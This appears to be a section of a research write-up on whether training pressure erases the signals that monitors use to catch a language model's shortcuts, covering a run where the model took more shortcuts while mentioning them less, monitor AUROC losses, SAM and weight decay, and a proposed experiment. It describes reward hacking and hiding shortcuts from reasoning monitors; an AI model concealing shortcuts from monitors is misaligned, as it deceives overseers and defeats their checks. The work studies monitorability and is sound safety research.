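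During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This comparison is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less.

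The 61% refers to words, not shortcuts. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, taking the 26% rise to reflect their number. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have increased from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The model would then have used far fewer of these terms while still mentioning most of its shortcuts.

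The share of shortcut solutions that a monitor can catch by flagging any mention of a shortcut fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If ordinary solutions never mention a shortcut, the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.82. This is harmful erasure because shortcuts became more common while the solutions that used them became less likely to mention them.

### Side effects and direct pressure

The Google result does not show that SAM or weight decay would have the same effect, because the training pressure acted directly on the text that a monitor reads. Let m be the strength of a marker and ∇m its gradient with respect to the weights. With learning rate η, each penalty changes m in one small step by about the following amount:

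| Penalty added to the loss | Change in the marker |
|---|---|
| Direct penalty on the marker, λm | −ηλ‖∇m‖² |
| Weight decay, ½γ‖w‖² | −ηγ(∇m · w) |
| SAM, roughly ρ‖∇L‖ | −ηρ(∇m · ∇‖∇L‖) |

The direct penalty always pushes the marker down, unless the marker has no slope. SAM and weight decay can push it either way. In Google's run, the model could presumably also avoid some of the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it. SAM and weight decay don't reward the model for leaving a shortcut unmentioned.

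Results on confidence show the difference between training against a signal and changing it as a side effect. Label smoothing, which trains directly against extreme confidence, made wrong answers harder to detect in the 110-layer network, while SAM, which changes confidence as a side effect, made them easier to detect. A side effect can still do harm, but knowing that training included a penalty isn't enough to predict whether it will.

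SAM is much closer to direct pressure on monitors that read curvature in the weights, because it penalizes sharpness itself. Saturation is the counterpart of a silent shortcut, since it lets a network lower its curvature without correcting its errors. The analogy with Google's run therefore gives more reason to worry about curvature monitors than about probes or monitors of written reasoning.

A developer can also create direct pressure by accident. If they train ten models with different amounts of weight decay and keep the one that triggers the fewest alarms, they are selecting for errors the monitor misses as well as for fewer errors.

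### What a comparable test would need

A comparable test would train the same language model with and without SAM on tasks that allow shortcuts, repeating each run several times. If training penalizes shortcuts, the penalty should not be based on the written reasoning. A separate run with a penalty that is based on it would show whether the test can detect erasure. Researchers would also need to measure curvature, because SAM does not always lead to a flatter minimum.

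Researchers would also have to identify shortcuts by examining the solutions, without relying on the monitor. They could then compare the share of shortcuts that the model does not mention in its written reasoning, and the AUROC of probes on the shortcuts that remain. Testing both the old probe and a retrained one would show whether a marker has moved or vanished. The same design would work for weight decay.

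About 40 independent shortcuts from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in silent shortcuts from 11.2% to 36.4% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 14% would take about 2,200 from each. Side effects may well be closer to the smaller rise, so a small experiment that found no change would not rule them out. Cheng also reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the results could differ between model families.
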